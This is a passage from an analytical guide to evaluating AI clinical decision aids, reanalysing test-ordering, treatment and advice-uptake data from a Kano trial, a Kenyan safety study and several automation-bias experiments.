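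Statisticians call this verification bias. The corrected estimate depends heavily on a few cases, because each of the five cancers found after a normal scan represents ten people. With four instead of five, the estimate would be 62.5%. Test orders in a clinic are an extreme case of this bias. The clinician's suspicion takes the place of the scan result, and if nobody tests the patients the clinician did not suspect, the records show none of the cases the clinician missed.

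In the Kano study, Abaluck and colleagues dealt with this by choosing whom to screen by age, sex and symptoms, whatever the health worker had ordered. Every patient was eligible for malaria screening, women and girls from the age of seven for urinary infection, and adults for anaemia. Research staff then asked about symptoms:

- Malaria: fever in the last 24 hours.
- Urinary infection: pain or burning on urinating, blood in the urine, a frequent urge to urinate, or abnormal discharge.
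- Anaemia: tiredness, a racing heart or bleeding for at least four weeks, dizziness, difficulty breathing, pregnancy or a recent birth.

Patients with at least one listed symptom were offered a test. Abaluck's team explained in their pre-analysis plan that they wanted to include every patient whom at least some clinicians would test. They counted patients with no listed symptom and no test result as free of the condition.

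### Four measures from one set of counts

Once the evaluator knows who has the condition, four measures describe how well a clinician's orders fit:

- Tested negatives are patients for whom the clinician ordered a test and who did not have the condition.
- Missed positives are patients who had the condition and for whom the clinician ordered no test.
- Yield is the share of ordered tests that come back positive.
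- The share of cases tested is the number of patients with the condition for whom the clinician ordered a test, divided by everyone who had it.

Of the 449 adults whose anaemia status was known, 49 were anaemic. Without the aid, the health workers ordered a test for 4 of the 49 (the share of cases tested, 8%) and for 37 of the others (tested negatives). They ordered no test for the remaining 45 anaemic adults (missed positives). Of the 41 tests they ordered, 4 were for anaemic adults (the yield, 9.8%). The table gives the same measures for all three conditions, excluding patients with missing test results.

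| Condition and plan | Positive tests | Tested negatives | Missed positives | Yield | Share of cases tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anaemia, without the aid | 4 | 37 | 45 | 9.8% | 8% |
| Anaemia, with the aid | 5 | 60 | 44 | 7.7% | 10% |
| Anaemia, physician | 4 | 16 | 45 | 20.0% | 8% |
| Urinary infection, without the aid | 2 | 25 | 13 | 7.4% | 13% |
| Urinary infection, with the aid | 3 | 38 | 12 | 7.3% | 20% |
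| Urinary infection, physician | 3 | 11 | 12 | 21.4% | 20% |
| Malaria, without the aid | 13 | 300 | 2 | 4.2% | 87% |
| Malaria, with the aid | 12 | 278 | 3 | 4.1% | 80% |
| Malaria, physician | 9 | 129 | 6 | 6.5% | 60% |

No single column is enough to judge test ordering, because a clinician can test 100% of cases by testing everybody and avoid tested negatives by testing nobody. Yield is also hard to interpret without knowing how common the condition is. In the whole group, 10.9% had anaemia, so the workers' unassisted orders, with a yield of 9.8%, picked out anaemic patients no better than random selection would have. The physicians' yield was about twice the group's rate, though they too ordered a test for only four of the 49 anaemic patients.

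The study's concordance measures use those physicians as the standard, but they are a weak standard here. With the aid, the workers became significantly less likely to omit an anaemia test that the physician had ordered. This counts as an improvement in concordance, but the workers found only one more case.

Abaluck and colleagues describe the physicians as more efficient than the workers because they ordered far fewer tests and had almost identical rates of missed positives. The malaria rates look close as a share of all patients (1.0% for physicians and 0.3% for workers), but of the 15 people who had malaria, the physicians left six without a test and the workers left two. With so few cases, the difference may be chance, but malaria can kill, and reporting missed cases as a percentage of all patients makes the difference hard to see.

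### What the added tests found

The yield of all tests ordered with the aid mixes the tests the worker would have ordered anyway with the ones the aid brought about. To judge the aid, an evaluator needs the yield of the added tests:

Yield of added tests = change in positive tests / change in all tests with a known result

For anaemia, the yield of the extra tests is (5 − 4) / (65 − 41), or one in 24 (4.2%). The average yield with the aid, 7.7%, is almost twice as high, so it would make the extra tests look more worthwhile than they were. If the workers had drawn 24 names at random from the adults they had not planned to test, they could have expected to find two or three anaemic patients. A random draw would do as badly as the aid about one time in four, so this result does not establish that the advice was worse than chance, but there is no sign that it was better.

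The added urine tests did slightly better relative to the rest. The workers ordered 14 more and found one more infection, a yield of 7.1%, which is close to the 7.4% from their original orders.

With malaria, the aid had the opposite effect. The workers ordered 23 fewer tests but did not get better at choosing whom to test. Of the tests they dropped, 22 would have been negative and one positive (4.3%), about the same positive rate as among the tests they kept (4.1%).

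The one malaria case was lost because the worker misunderstood the model's advice to make sure the malaria test was positive before starting treatment. The worker deleted the test and left the malaria drug in the plan. Under test allocation, this patient is a missed positive. But the patient did have malaria, so the plan would be correct on a measure of treatment if the drug and dose were right.

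These are net changes, so added tests cancel out dropped ones. The published standard errors make it possible to estimate how many of each there were. For each condition, only one patient who had it gained or lost a test. Among patients without malaria, the workers seem to have dropped about 40 tests and added about 17, for a net change of 22.

The changes went in the direction we would expect from the prompt. The researchers had told the model to recommend a malaria test only if nothing else explained the fever, and to recommend an anaemia test for long-lasting tiredness, dizziness or breathlessness. The fall in malaria tests may therefore be due as much to this rule as to the model's medical judgement. The anaemia rule could hardly pick out the right patients, since most adults in the clinic had one of the symptoms on a similar list from the researchers.

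The fall in malaria tests also came mostly from the first weeks. Abaluck and colleagues repeated the analysis for patients seen after February 25 and describe the results as qualitatively unchanged, which is true for anaemia and urinary infection. For malaria, the share of tested negatives fell by only 1.4 percentage points, with a standard error just as large, compared with 3.8 points in the full sample. About 16 of the 22 negative tests removed were for the 151 patients seen before that date. The workers' first drafts included a needless malaria test for about 64% of these early patients and 48% of later ones. Earlier advice may have taught workers to leave the test out of their first drafts. But different workers rotated through the study, and the early patients were more often seriously ill, so other explanations are just as possible.

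### Where the paper's text and tables differ

These figures differ from those in the paper's text. For anaemia, the text gives 27 added tests with one positive, a yield of 3.7%. Three of the 27 had no result, because the patient refused the test or it was not done for another reason, and the text in effect counts them as negative. The text also gives 15 added urine tests instead of 14 because it includes one with no result. For malaria, the text gives 30 negative tests removed, but the table of counts gives 22 negative and seven with no result.

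The largest discrepancy is in the share of patients for whom the workers ordered a malaria test that came back negative. This is 32.7% in the text and 52.2% in the main table. The table matches the counts, since 300 of 575 is 52.2%. The lower figure appears to be left over from an earlier draft. In slides from September 2025, Abaluck's team reported 32.7% for a narrower measure, which counted a negative test against the worker only if the physician had not also ordered it.

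The tables are the safer source because, according to Sautmann and colleagues on the study's reproducibility page, a World Bank team reran the analysis and reproduced them. Outsiders can't easily repeat this check because access to the patient data is restricted.

The narrower measure is useful in its own right because it counts a negative test against a clinician only if a better-informed colleague would not have ordered it. A clinician who tests ten feverish children for malaria and finds it in one has done nothing wrong by testing the other nine, and the physicians in Kano ordered 129 malaria tests that came back negative. By this measure the pattern stayed the same, with fewer needless tests for malaria and more for the other two conditions.

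### When a test is worth ordering

Whether one positive result justifies 14 or 24 tests depends on what the test costs and what the result is worth. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) set out the reasoning that medical decision theorists still use. It defines two thresholds for the probability that the patient has the disease. Below the lower one, called the testing threshold, the clinician should neither test nor treat. Above the upper one, the clinician should treat without testing, so a test is useful only when the probability falls between the two.

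A test helps only by changing what the clinician does, so a clinical officer who will hand out malaria tablets whatever the result gains nothing from it. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, which applies the two thresholds to rural Burkina Faso, argues that a test has a cost and should not be done if its result is irrelevant to the decision.

For a test that never errs, the testing threshold follows from a simple comparison. Let p be the chance that the patient has the disease, b the benefit of finding and treating it, and c the cost of the test. The test is worth ordering if

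p × b > c, or equivalently p > c / b

The urine test in Kano cost 50 cents. If finding and treating a urinary infection is worth $20 to the patient (an invented figure), the threshold is 0.50 / 20, or 2.5%. The added tests had a yield of about 7%, well above that threshold. At that yield, workers ordered about 14 extra tests, costing $7, for each additional infection they found, so the tests were worthwhile if treating that infection was worth more than $7. Abaluck and colleagues accept that the added tests could be worthwhile even though most were negative.

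But real tests err, and the cost of errors can exceed the price of the test. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* gives a fuller formula:

Testing threshold = [(1 − Sp) × l + c] / [(1 − Sp) × l + Se × b]

Se is sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the test identifies. Sp is specificity, the share of people without the disease who get a negative result. The letter l stands for the loss from treating someone who is not ill, and c includes any harm from the test itself. Suppose the urine test has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and a needless course of antibiotics does $5 of harm. With b still at $20, the threshold becomes (0.50 + 0.50) / (0.50 + 16), or 6.1%. The added tests barely meet it, and they no longer do if we also count the patient's time or put a higher price on antibiotic resistance in the community.

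The yield is also very uncertain. One positive in 14 is compatible with a true yield from 0.2% to 34%, which puts the cost of finding an infection between about $1.50 and $280. An evaluator can use the rule to calculate the yield an aid would need, but one extra infection is too little evidence to tell whether this aid reached it.

The same arithmetic casts doubt on the idea that physicians test for malaria more efficiently. The workers' unassisted plans contained 175 more malaria tests with a known result than the physicians' plans and would have found four more cases, or about one for every 44 extra tests. If a malaria test cost a dollar, finding each extra case would cost $44. Abaluck and colleagues estimate that a child whose uncomplicated malaria goes untreated loses 11 weeks of healthy life as a result. Most of their patients were adults, for whom the loss may be smaller, but $44 is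 a low price for preventing a loss close to that size.

### From the test to the treatment

A well-chosen test is useless if the patient then gets the wrong drug. Abaluck and colleagues therefore also measured treatment misallocation, which they had named in advance as one of their four main outcomes. Each observation is a patient and a condition, so an adult woman contributes three. A plan is misallocated for that condition in either of two cases:

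- Overtreatment: the patient does not have the condition, but the plan treats it without waiting for a positive test.
- Undertreatment: the patient has the condition, but the plan contains no treatment for it, or the wrong drug or dose.

Some workers prescribed vitamins without iron for anaemia. This was overtreatment if the patient was not anaemic and undertreatment if they were, because iron was the ingredient that would have helped. A plan that said "test for malaria and give the drug only if positive" was correct whatever the result, provided the drug and dose were right.

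| Condition | Misallocated without the aid | Change with the aid, in percentage points (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 7.4% | −0.4 (0.4) |
| Malaria | 3.0% | −0.2 (0.6) |
| Urinary infection | 6.0% | −0.6 (0.4) |
| Anaemia | 14.4% | −0.7 (0.7) |

None of the changes is statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the overall change runs from a fall of about 1.2 points to a rise of about 0.4.

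The misallocation rate of 7.4% makes care look better than it was because it is calculated over all 1,378 observations, only 79 of which were actual cases of malaria, urinary infection or anaemia. The slides split the rate into overtreatment, at 2.8% of observations, and undertreatment, at 4.7%, or about 65 observations. So about 65 of the 79 cases, more than four in five, would have gone without the correct treatment. With the aid, that number fell by one or two.

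A worker who ignored all three conditions, ordering no tests and giving no treatment, would be wrong in all 79 cases and right in the other 1,299. The overall misallocation rate would be 5.7%, lower than the real workers' rate. When most patients don't have the condition, a worker can score well on a single error rate by doing nothing, so an evaluator should report overtreatment among people without the condition separately from undertreatment among people with it.

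Overtreatment was probably lower than in everyday practice, because the workers faced no pressure from patients and most wrote plans that made treatment depend on a positive test. The slides also include a check of whether each plan was consistent with itself, which needs no laboratory result. In 2.6% of observations the worker intended to treat a condition without ordering the test for it, and in 7.0% the drug or dose was wrong for the condition the worker had in mind. The aid changed neither figure, although a language model could have found these errors from the note alone.

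### How far the laboratory results can be trusted

The main weakness is the small number of cases. For malaria, the workers' first drafts missed only two of 15, so even a perfect aid could not have produced a statistically significant improvement. For anaemia, the first drafts included a test for only four of 49 patients, so a significant improvement was possible. By the usual exact test for paired yes-or-no results, the aid would have had to add a test for six anaemic patients without losing any, but it added one. The lack of a significant increase in detection is therefore uninformative for malaria, fairly informative for anaemia, and somewhere in between for urinary infection, which had 15 cases.

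An evaluator can plan for this by estimating how many patients the study needs and choosing conditions that are common where and when it takes place. At the rates in Kano, finding 200 anaemic adults would take about 1,800 patients, and finding 200 people with malaria about 7,700. Abaluck and colleagues worked in the dry season, when malaria is rare. If it had been ten times as common, the 23 tests the workers dropped might have included those of ten infected patients instead of one, and the same advice would have looked dangerous.

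Missing results are another problem. Besides refusals, *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* lists unavailable equipment and decisions to test only some people as common causes. In Kano, about one in ten results was missing. The patients without results had symptoms or a clinician's order, so they were probably more likely to be ill than the people whom the researchers counted as negative without a test. Three of the 27 added anaemia tests had no result, so the yield was between 3.7% (if none of the three patients was anaemic) and 15% (if all three were).

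As a check, Abaluck and colleagues repeated the analysis using only patients with an actual laboratory result, and found broadly similar effects. But the number of added urine tests fell from 14 to six, because the other eight were for women and girls who had reported no urinary symptoms and were not tested. With one positive result in six, the yield rose from 7% to 17%.

The paper compares the yield of the added urine tests with the 4% infection rate in the whole group, and finds the added tests slightly better. But among patients who had a urine test, 12% were positive. Whether the aid picked patients well therefore depends on which tests and which benchmark the evaluator uses, and the two have to match.

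Counting people without symptoms as negative is defensible for urinary infection, since a woman with no symptoms usually needs no treatment even if she has bacteria in her urine. It is less safe for malaria, because a patient whose fever broke two days ago would be counted as healthy. Of the 300 malaria tests in the workers' first drafts that were counted as negative, about 60 were for patients without symptoms, who had no laboratory test. Testing a random sample of patients without symptoms would show how many cases the symptom list misses, at a modest cost.

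### Inferring mistakes from routine records

Few evaluators can test hundreds of people whom no clinician wanted to test, but economists have developed a way to look for over-testing and under-testing in records that hospitals already keep. It starts from the idea that a sensible clinician first tests the patients most likely to have the disease and stops at the testing threshold. The yield among the tested patients who were least likely to have the disease then shows where the clinician stopped. If that yield is close to zero, the clinician tested too many people.

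The average yield can't show whether an officer is testing patients who are unlikely to have malaria. Suppose an officer tests 20 patients who each have a 40% chance of malaria and 20 who each have a 2% chance. The average yield is 21%, which looks like careful testing even though half the tests were nearly pointless. To detect this, the evaluator has to separate patients who were likely to have malaria from those who weren't, using only what the officer could have known at the time.

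In *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2022), Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer used machine learning to study how emergency physicians test for heart attacks. They trained an algorithm on tested patients to predict, from the information available at the visit, who would turn out to have a blocked artery. They then compared its predictions with the physicians' choices. Physicians tested many patients whose predicted risk was so low that the tests rarely found anything, and left many patients with a high predicted risk untested. Both mistakes happened in the same hospital, so a rule that simply cut testing would have left even more high-risk patients untested.

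One objection is that untested patients differ from tested ones in ways the record does not contain. An algorithm may give two men with the same age, history and blood pressure the same risk, while the physician can see that one is grey and sweating and the other is joking with the nurse. If the physician tests only the first, the algorithm is trained on his result but not the other man's, and it overestimates the second man's risk. The decision not to test the second man may then look like under-testing even though it was good judgement.

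Mullainathan and Obermeyer answered this in two ways. They followed the untested patients with high predicted risk and found that many had heart attacks or other serious cardiac problems, or died, soon after the visit, which should not happen if the physicians had correctly judged them to be safe. They also compared patients who arrived during shifts that tested more with those who arrived during shifts that tested less. These groups should be similar because patients don't choose their shift. High-risk patients did better afterwards if they arrived when staff tested more, but low-risk patients did not benefit.

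The method needs very large records and a disease whose missed cases soon become apparent. A missed heart attack often brings the patient back to a hospital. A woman with untreated anaemia may just stay tired, and a patient whose malaria the clinic missed may buy tablets at a market stall, so neither missed diagnosis would appear in the clinic's records. With routine records alone, researchers in Kano would have seen anaemia tests rise from 41 to 65 and their yield fall from 10% to 8%, but they could not have known that more than 40 anaemic patients had no test in either plan.

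## Checking whether clinicians take good advice and refuse bad advice

The health workers in Kano ordered 24 more anaemia tests but found only one more case. The aid may have recommended tests for the wrong patients, or it may have given both good and bad advice and the workers chose badly between them. The laboratory results can't show which happened, because they apply only to the final orders. To find out, an evaluator has to check whether each recommendation was good and whether the clinician followed it.

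Developers leave the decision to the clinician partly as a safeguard, assuming that a trained person will filter out the aid's mistakes. Uptake, the share of recommendations the clinician includes in the plan, is easy to calculate but does not test this assumption.

### Two rates instead of one

Suppose an aid makes 100 recommendations, of which 60 are good and 40 are bad, and two clinical officers each follow 40 of them. The first officer follows 24 good ones and 16 bad ones. The second follows 38 good ones and 2 bad ones. Both have an uptake of 40%, but only the second is filtering. Two separate rates make the difference visible:

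Uptake of good advice = good recommendations followed / good recommendations made

Uptake of bad advice = bad recommendations followed / bad recommendations made

Gap = uptake of good advice − uptake of bad advice

The first officer's rates are both 40%, a gap of zero, as random picking would produce. The second officer's are 63% and 5%, a gap of 58 percentage points. An officer who follows all advice or none of it also has a gap of zero, so an evaluator should report both rates along with the gap.

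Whether patients benefit also depends on how much of the advice is good. Clinicians can sensibly follow all of it if the aid is right 95% of the time and its mistakes are minor.

### What the health workers in Kano followed

Abaluck and colleagues used GPT-5 to split the aid's feedback into separate recommendations and compare each one with the on-site physician's note for the same patient. They classified a recommendation as good if it would bring the worker's plan closer to the physician's, for example by adding a drug the physician had prescribed, and bad if it would move the plan further away. They then used GPT-5 to identify which recommendations the worker had followed by comparing the worker's two plans.

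The aid made 3.76 recommendations per patient on average, although it was prompted to be brief. Of these, 1.98 were good, 1.32 were bad and 0.45 were neither clearly good nor clearly bad, such as replacing one drug the physician had not prescribed with another. The workers followed 34% of all recommendations. The rates in this table are calculated from the published averages.

| Kind of recommendation | Good: followed / made, per patient | Bad: followed / made, per patient | Uptake of good advice | Uptake of bad advice | Gap (points) |
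|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.74 / 1.98 | 0.44 / 1.32 | 37% | 34% | 4 |
| Prescriptions | 0.25 / 0.49 | 0.15 / 0.43 | 52% | 35% | 17 |
| Laboratory tests | 0.18 / 0.37 | 0.22 / 0.49 | 48% | 45% | 3 |
| Care instructions | 0.12 / 0.36 | 0.02 / 0.16 | 34% | 11% | 22 |
| History and examination | 0.18 / 0.73 | 0.05 / 0.22 | 24% | 23% | 1 |

The overall gap of 4 points could be due to chance, since a rough calculation that treats every recommendation as independent gives a margin of error of about 4 points either way. The gaps for prescriptions and care instructions are well outside their margins, so the workers had some ability to tell good advice from bad on drugs and on what to tell the patient. They had almost none on tests, which fits the laboratory results.

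The overall figure understates how well the workers told good advice from bad, because they followed some kinds of advice less often than others. More than a third of the good recommendations were about history and examination, compared with a sixth of the bad ones. Workers rarely followed this advice, probably because it meant going back to the patient with more questions, while adding a test takes a few clicks. If good and bad recommendations had been spread evenly across the four kinds of advice, the gap between how often workers followed good and bad ones would have been about 10 points.

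Abaluck and colleagues report that 58% of the recommendations the workers followed brought the plan closer to the physician's. This suggests little selection, because 53% of all the recommendations would have done so. For laboratory tests, the figures were 43% of those followed and 40% of those made.

By ignoring most of the advice, the workers avoided 0.88 bad recommendations per patient but also missed 1.24 good ones. On a simple count, accepting everything would have brought them closer to the physician's plan. For prescriptions, however, the workers' choices did slightly better than accepting everything. For tests, ignoring the aid would have been best, since more of its recommendations were bad than good. Like the concordance measures, these counts give every item equal weight, so they can't show which policy would have been best for patients.

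GPT-5's labels are another weakness. If it had mislabelled one recommendation in five at random, the true overall gap would be about 7 points instead of 4, because such errors make the good and bad groups look more alike. GPT-5 also judged which recommendations the workers had followed, using a list that already showed its labels, so the labels could have influenced that judgement. An evaluator who copies the method should hide the labels at the second step and have clinicians label a sample by hand.

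### Giving the model the physician's observations

To measure how much gaps in the health workers' notes had worsened the advice, Abaluck and colleagues built an artificial note for each patient that combined the physician's account of the symptoms and examination with the health worker's diagnosis and plan. They sent these notes to the model with the original prompt and had GPT-5 label the new recommendations in the same way.

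Advice on tests improved. Good recommendations rose from 0.37 to 0.47 per patient and bad ones fell from 0.49 to 0.42, so good advice went from 40% to 49% of all recommendations on tests. For prescriptions and care instructions, the changes were tiny and not statistically significant. Across all kinds of advice, good recommendations stayed at about 1.98 per patient and bad ones fell from 1.32 to 1.25.

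Better notes removed only about 6% of the bad advice, which suggests that incomplete notes were not the main problem. Even that figure may overstate the benefit of more complete notes. A physician who suspects a urinary infection asks about it and records the answers, so the notes may have pointed the model towards the physician's own plan. Abaluck and colleagues could not tell whether the rest of the bad advice arose because the physician's notes were also incomplete or because the model interpreted the same facts differently.

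### Harmful advice in the Kenyan safety study

In Kano, advice counted as bad if it differed from what the physician did, and much of it may have been harmless. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (March 2026), by researchers who also ran the randomised trial at Penda Health, looked for advice that could harm a patient. Thirty Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 in which a clinician had requested advice from AI Consult. For each visit, a reviewer could compare the clinician's first note, the advice and the final note.

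The physicians found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 visits (7.8%) and considered 37 of them a major safety concern. The most common faults were recommending an inappropriate drug and omitting an important possible diagnosis. The model's output included invented or inaccurate statements in 50 visits. In one, it expanded "FGC" as "female genital circumcision" when the clinician had meant "fair general condition". In another, it flagged an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, though that level is expected at Nairobi's altitude.

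Clinicians fully adopted the harmful advice in 25 of the 115 visits and partly adopted it in 42, so at least some of it reached the final record in 67 (58%). A follow-up by Penda's quality team found no patient who was harmed as a result.

The benefits were smaller than the paper's abstract suggests. According to the abstract, risks in the clinician's first note were fully mitigated in 118 visits (8.0%). According to the results section, the risk was fully removed in 67 visits (4.6%) and partly removed in 51 (3.5%). In another 362 visits, the model gave helpful guidance about a risky plan, but the clinician went ahead with it anyway.

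The researchers conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice (58%) than on beneficial advice (22%). The 22% appears to be the 118 visits as a share of all visits with a risky first note, including some in which the model offered no help. If we count only visits with helpful guidance, the rate is 118 of 480, or 25%. Subtracting the 58% for harmful advice then gives minus 33 points, which would mean that clinicians did far worse than a coin toss.

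This result is hard to believe, and the way the reviewers counted may explain much of it. After the study, the researchers audited the cases marked as major concerns and found that most were omissions, such as the model endorsing a wrong treatment already in the clinician's note. Leaving the note unchanged after such a response counted as adopting harmful advice, but leaving it unchanged after a good correction counted as rejecting good advice. Clinicians left the note unchanged in 62% of all visits, so inaction alone would raise the adoption rate for harmful advice and lower it for good advice.

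This would account for the whole difference only if about 51 of the 67 adopted recommendations endorsed what the clinician had already written. The audit is consistent with that but doesn't establish it, because it covered only the major concerns. The study does show that clinicians can't be relied on to catch the model's mistakes, whether it makes a wrong suggestion or fails to object.

### A thousand red warnings

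In the randomised trial at Penda, Agweyu and colleagues had an expert panel review 1,000 of AI Consult's red warnings. The panel considered the advice definitely safe and appropriate in 494 cases and mostly so in 424 (92% in total). It rated 40 as neutral and 42 (4.2%) as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate.

Clinicians fully followed the advice in 195 cases (19.5%), partly followed it in 573 and did not follow it in 232. The panel judged the clinician's choice unjustified in 716 cases (71.6%). Even if those included all 232 cases in which clinicians rejected the advice, the other 484 involved clinicians who had followed at least part of it. In the panel's view, therefore, the typical fault at Penda was following only part of a good warning. An evaluator who recorded only "followed" or "ignored" would either miss this or exaggerate it, depending on how they classified the partial cases.

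If clinicians had followed half of the 42 doubtful warnings, the uncertainty would be about 15 percentage points in each direction, so a review of this size can measure how often clinicians take good advice well, but how often they take bad advice only roughly. A review of red warnings also misses false reassurance, in which a clinician takes bad advice by trusting a green signal when the plan contains an error.

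### Who decides what counts as good advice

Every rate in this section depends on which advice was judged good, and the studies used different standards. In Kano, the standard was whatever the on-site physician had done. A recommendation to treat high blood pressure counted as bad if the physician had left it untreated, although the academic reviewers valued that kind of advice. If the academics had set the standard, more of the aid's recommendations would probably have counted as good, and the workers who followed them would have appeared better at telling good advice from bad.

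At Penda, the physicians who reviewed the 1,469 visits relied on national guidelines and their own judgement, and found that 99% of the responses agreed with local guidelines. In Kano, 35% of recommendations would have moved the plan further from the physician's. The two studies differed in their aids and clinicians, and also in what they measured. Many recommendations agree with a guideline but are still not what a physician would do for the particular patient.

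It also matters who the judges are. Penda, which operates the aid, recruited the 30 reviewers. Before starting, they had to score 30 practice records, and they could pass with up to half of their answers one step off those agreed by four of the researchers. All of them passed. A second reviewer checked only a tenth of the visits, and one reviewer raised ten of the 37 major safety concerns.

Clinicians sometimes have good reasons to refuse advice that looks sound to a reviewer. When the model's recommendations at Penda were inappropriate, it was often because they named tests the clinics could not run or drugs not on local lists. A clinician there knows this at once, but a reviewer elsewhere may not. Adding a short field where clinicians give their reason whenever they reject an important recommendation would help reviewers tell sensible refusals from mistaken ones.

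For a few conditions, the evaluator can judge advice by laboratory results instead of by what a physician ordered. A recommendation to test for malaria is then good if the patient turns out to have malaria. This standard doesn't depend on the opinion of either the clinician or the physician, but it treats every recommendation that leads to a negative test as bad advice. An evaluator could instead count a recommended test as good if the patient's risk was above the testing threshold, which requires estimating that risk using data from other patients with similar symptoms.

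The evaluator should set the standard for judging the advice before looking at the clinicians' choices. Reviewers who know that a clinician rejected a recommendation and that the patient recovered may find it easier to believe that the recommendation was bad.

### Experiments with wrong advice

In an experiment, researchers can use cases with known answers and decide how often the advice is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically.

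Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. One group saw the original recommendations, and the other saw a set in which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Three physicians who did not know which group each answer came from scored the answers on the diagnoses considered, the evidence cited and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with the original advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with the original advice and 76.1% with the flawed advice.

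These averages include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the errors lowered scores only on the other three, the loss on those was about 28 points, twice the published figure. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether physicians with flawed advice did worse than they would have alone. It does show that, even after 20 hours of training, physicians did not reliably reject flawed advice.

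Experience only partly protects clinicians from bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review, describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

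Both experiments measured the damage done by wrong advice. Judging an aid also requires measuring the benefit of correct advice, and Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. Forty-six physicians answered multiple-choice questions about skin disease. They then saw a language model's answer with passages from guidelines and textbooks, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and could change their own answer. The wrong answers they saw were the model's own mistakes.

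Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians switched to the model's answer in 110 of the 171 cases (64%) where they were wrong and the model was right, and gave up the correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases (35%) where they were right and the model was wrong. This 29-point gap is much larger than in Kano. Both rates count only cases in which the advice could change whether the answer was right, so a physician who does nothing can't be credited with following it, as can happen in the Kenyan figures.

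The sources displayed with the answer made a large difference.

| Physician's opinion of the sources | Uptake of correct advice | Uptake of wrong advice | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 |
| None supports the answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 2 of 25 (8%) | 26 |

Physicians who found the sources convincing followed more of the correct advice and far more of the wrong advice, so they were worse at telling the two apart. They still gained overall, correcting 93 errors and changing 15 correct answers to wrong ones, because the model was usually right. But Chanda and colleagues did not randomly vary the sources, and physicians who already doubted an answer may have been quicker to dismiss the passages beneath it. The figures for wrong advice also come from only 48 decisions.

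Clinicians can also reject good advice. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists kept their own correct answer in 86% of the cases where the AI was wrong. In an experiment with only wrong advice, they would have seemed commendably cautious. But when they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched in just 10% of cases. They were ignoring nearly all of the AI's advice, so their accuracy hardly improved.

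### Whether clinicians notice that the advice is wrong

Bad advice would be less dangerous if it left clinicians unsure, since they might then ask a colleague or order another test. The evidence on whether it does is mixed. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right in 62.5% of cases when the AI suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it suggested a wrong one. They were somewhat more confident with the AI than without it, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance, and their confidence did not depend on whether the AI was right.

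*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reports more encouraging results. Three of the studies it reviews measured how wrong advice affected clinicians' confidence in their decisions, and two of them found that confidence fell. Two studies also found that clinicians rated correct advice as more useful than wrong advice. A clinician's opinion of a single recommendation can therefore be some indication of its quality, which is another reason to ask about individual recommendations as well as the tool.

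Wrong advice can also distort how clinicians interpret the results of treatment. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* describes experiments in which an AI system wrongly classified some simulated patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Most of the physicians gave those patients more doses and then judged the drug to be more effective for them. The physicians' attitudes to AI and views of its reliability made no detectable difference, so a survey of their trust in the system would not have identified those it misled.

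### Advice that nobody opens

The uptake rates so far cover only advice that clinicians saw. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) reports on a *Nature Medicine* study of SHAKED, an aid built on several language models. Researchers followed 1,138 patients over four weeks in two parallel units of a busy emergency department, one with the aid and one without. Expert reviewers rated 99 of 100 sampled responses as clinically appropriate, but patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units.

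Physicians' use of the aid fell from 68% to 30% over the study. Separately, the odds that a physician would open it fell by 28% with each additional hour on shift. At that rate, a physician who opens the aid for 60% of patients at the start of a shift would open it for 29% after four hours and 10% after eight.

Yesil attributes the decline to fatigue. This is plausible for the fall within a shift, and it fits the earlier survey at Kaiser Permanente, where most physicians said they were less likely to accept an alert when they were running late. But crowding or a different mix of patients later in the day could produce the same pattern. The fall over four weeks needs another explanation, such as fading novelty or a judgement that the aid was not worth the time. Physicians had not given up on it entirely, since the odds of their using it were about three times as high for radiology consultations.

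Uptake is lower when unopened advice is counted. If clinicians open an aid at 30% of visits and follow 37% of the good advice they see, only about 11% of the good advice it could have given ends up in a plan. An evaluator can find out what the unopened advice would have contained by running the model on every note and storing the result without displaying it, as Korom and colleagues did for the clinicians who worked without AI Consult. If the evaluator also records the hour of the shift, they can use the stored advice to check whether physicians stopped opening the aid just when their plans contained more mistakes.

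## Measuring harm and patients' health

An error count does not show how serious the errors are. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, there were more visits where the aid removed or reduced a risk than visits where its harmful advice reached the final record. Patients could still have been worse off overall if the harmful cases were more serious. To find out, an evaluator has to weigh errors by severity or observe what happens to patients.

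### Converting errors into healthy time lost

For the study in Kano, Abaluck and colleagues built a scale that measures harm in disability-adjusted life years, or DALYs. One DALY is a year of healthy life lost. A patient can lose it by dying a year early or by living for two years at half of perfect health. Six days of symptoms that lower quality of life by a third count as two healthy days lost.

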